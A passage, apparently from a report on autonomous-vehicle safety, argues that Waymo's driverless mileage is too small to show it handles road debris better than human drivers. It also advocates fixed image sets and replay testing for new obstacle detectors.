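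The lower crash rate that IIHS found for Waymo is based on about 80 million km of driverless travel, which is too little to show that the fleet handles debris better than people do. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one reported debris crash per 94 million km. At that rate, the expected number of debris crashes over Waymo's distance is 0.85, and the probability of having none is 43%. Even a record with no debris crashes would therefore be weak evidence that the fleet does better. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 280 million km without a debris crash.

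Fleet statistics also come late. Werling and colleagues describe an "Approval Trap", in which a company builds a vehicle and then tries to prove its safety through driving alone. With their illustrative rate of 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, a fleet would need about 20 million hours without such an injury to show that it is safer than human drivers. A thousand cars driving eight hours a day would take almost seven years to reach that total.

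During that time, the company would probably replace the detector several times, and the earlier crash record might not apply to the new version. With a fixed set of images, engineers can test each new version within hours and see whether it misses obstacles that earlier versions found. To learn whether those misses matter, they could replay recorded encounters through the complete driving software with the old and the new detector and compare when the car would brake.
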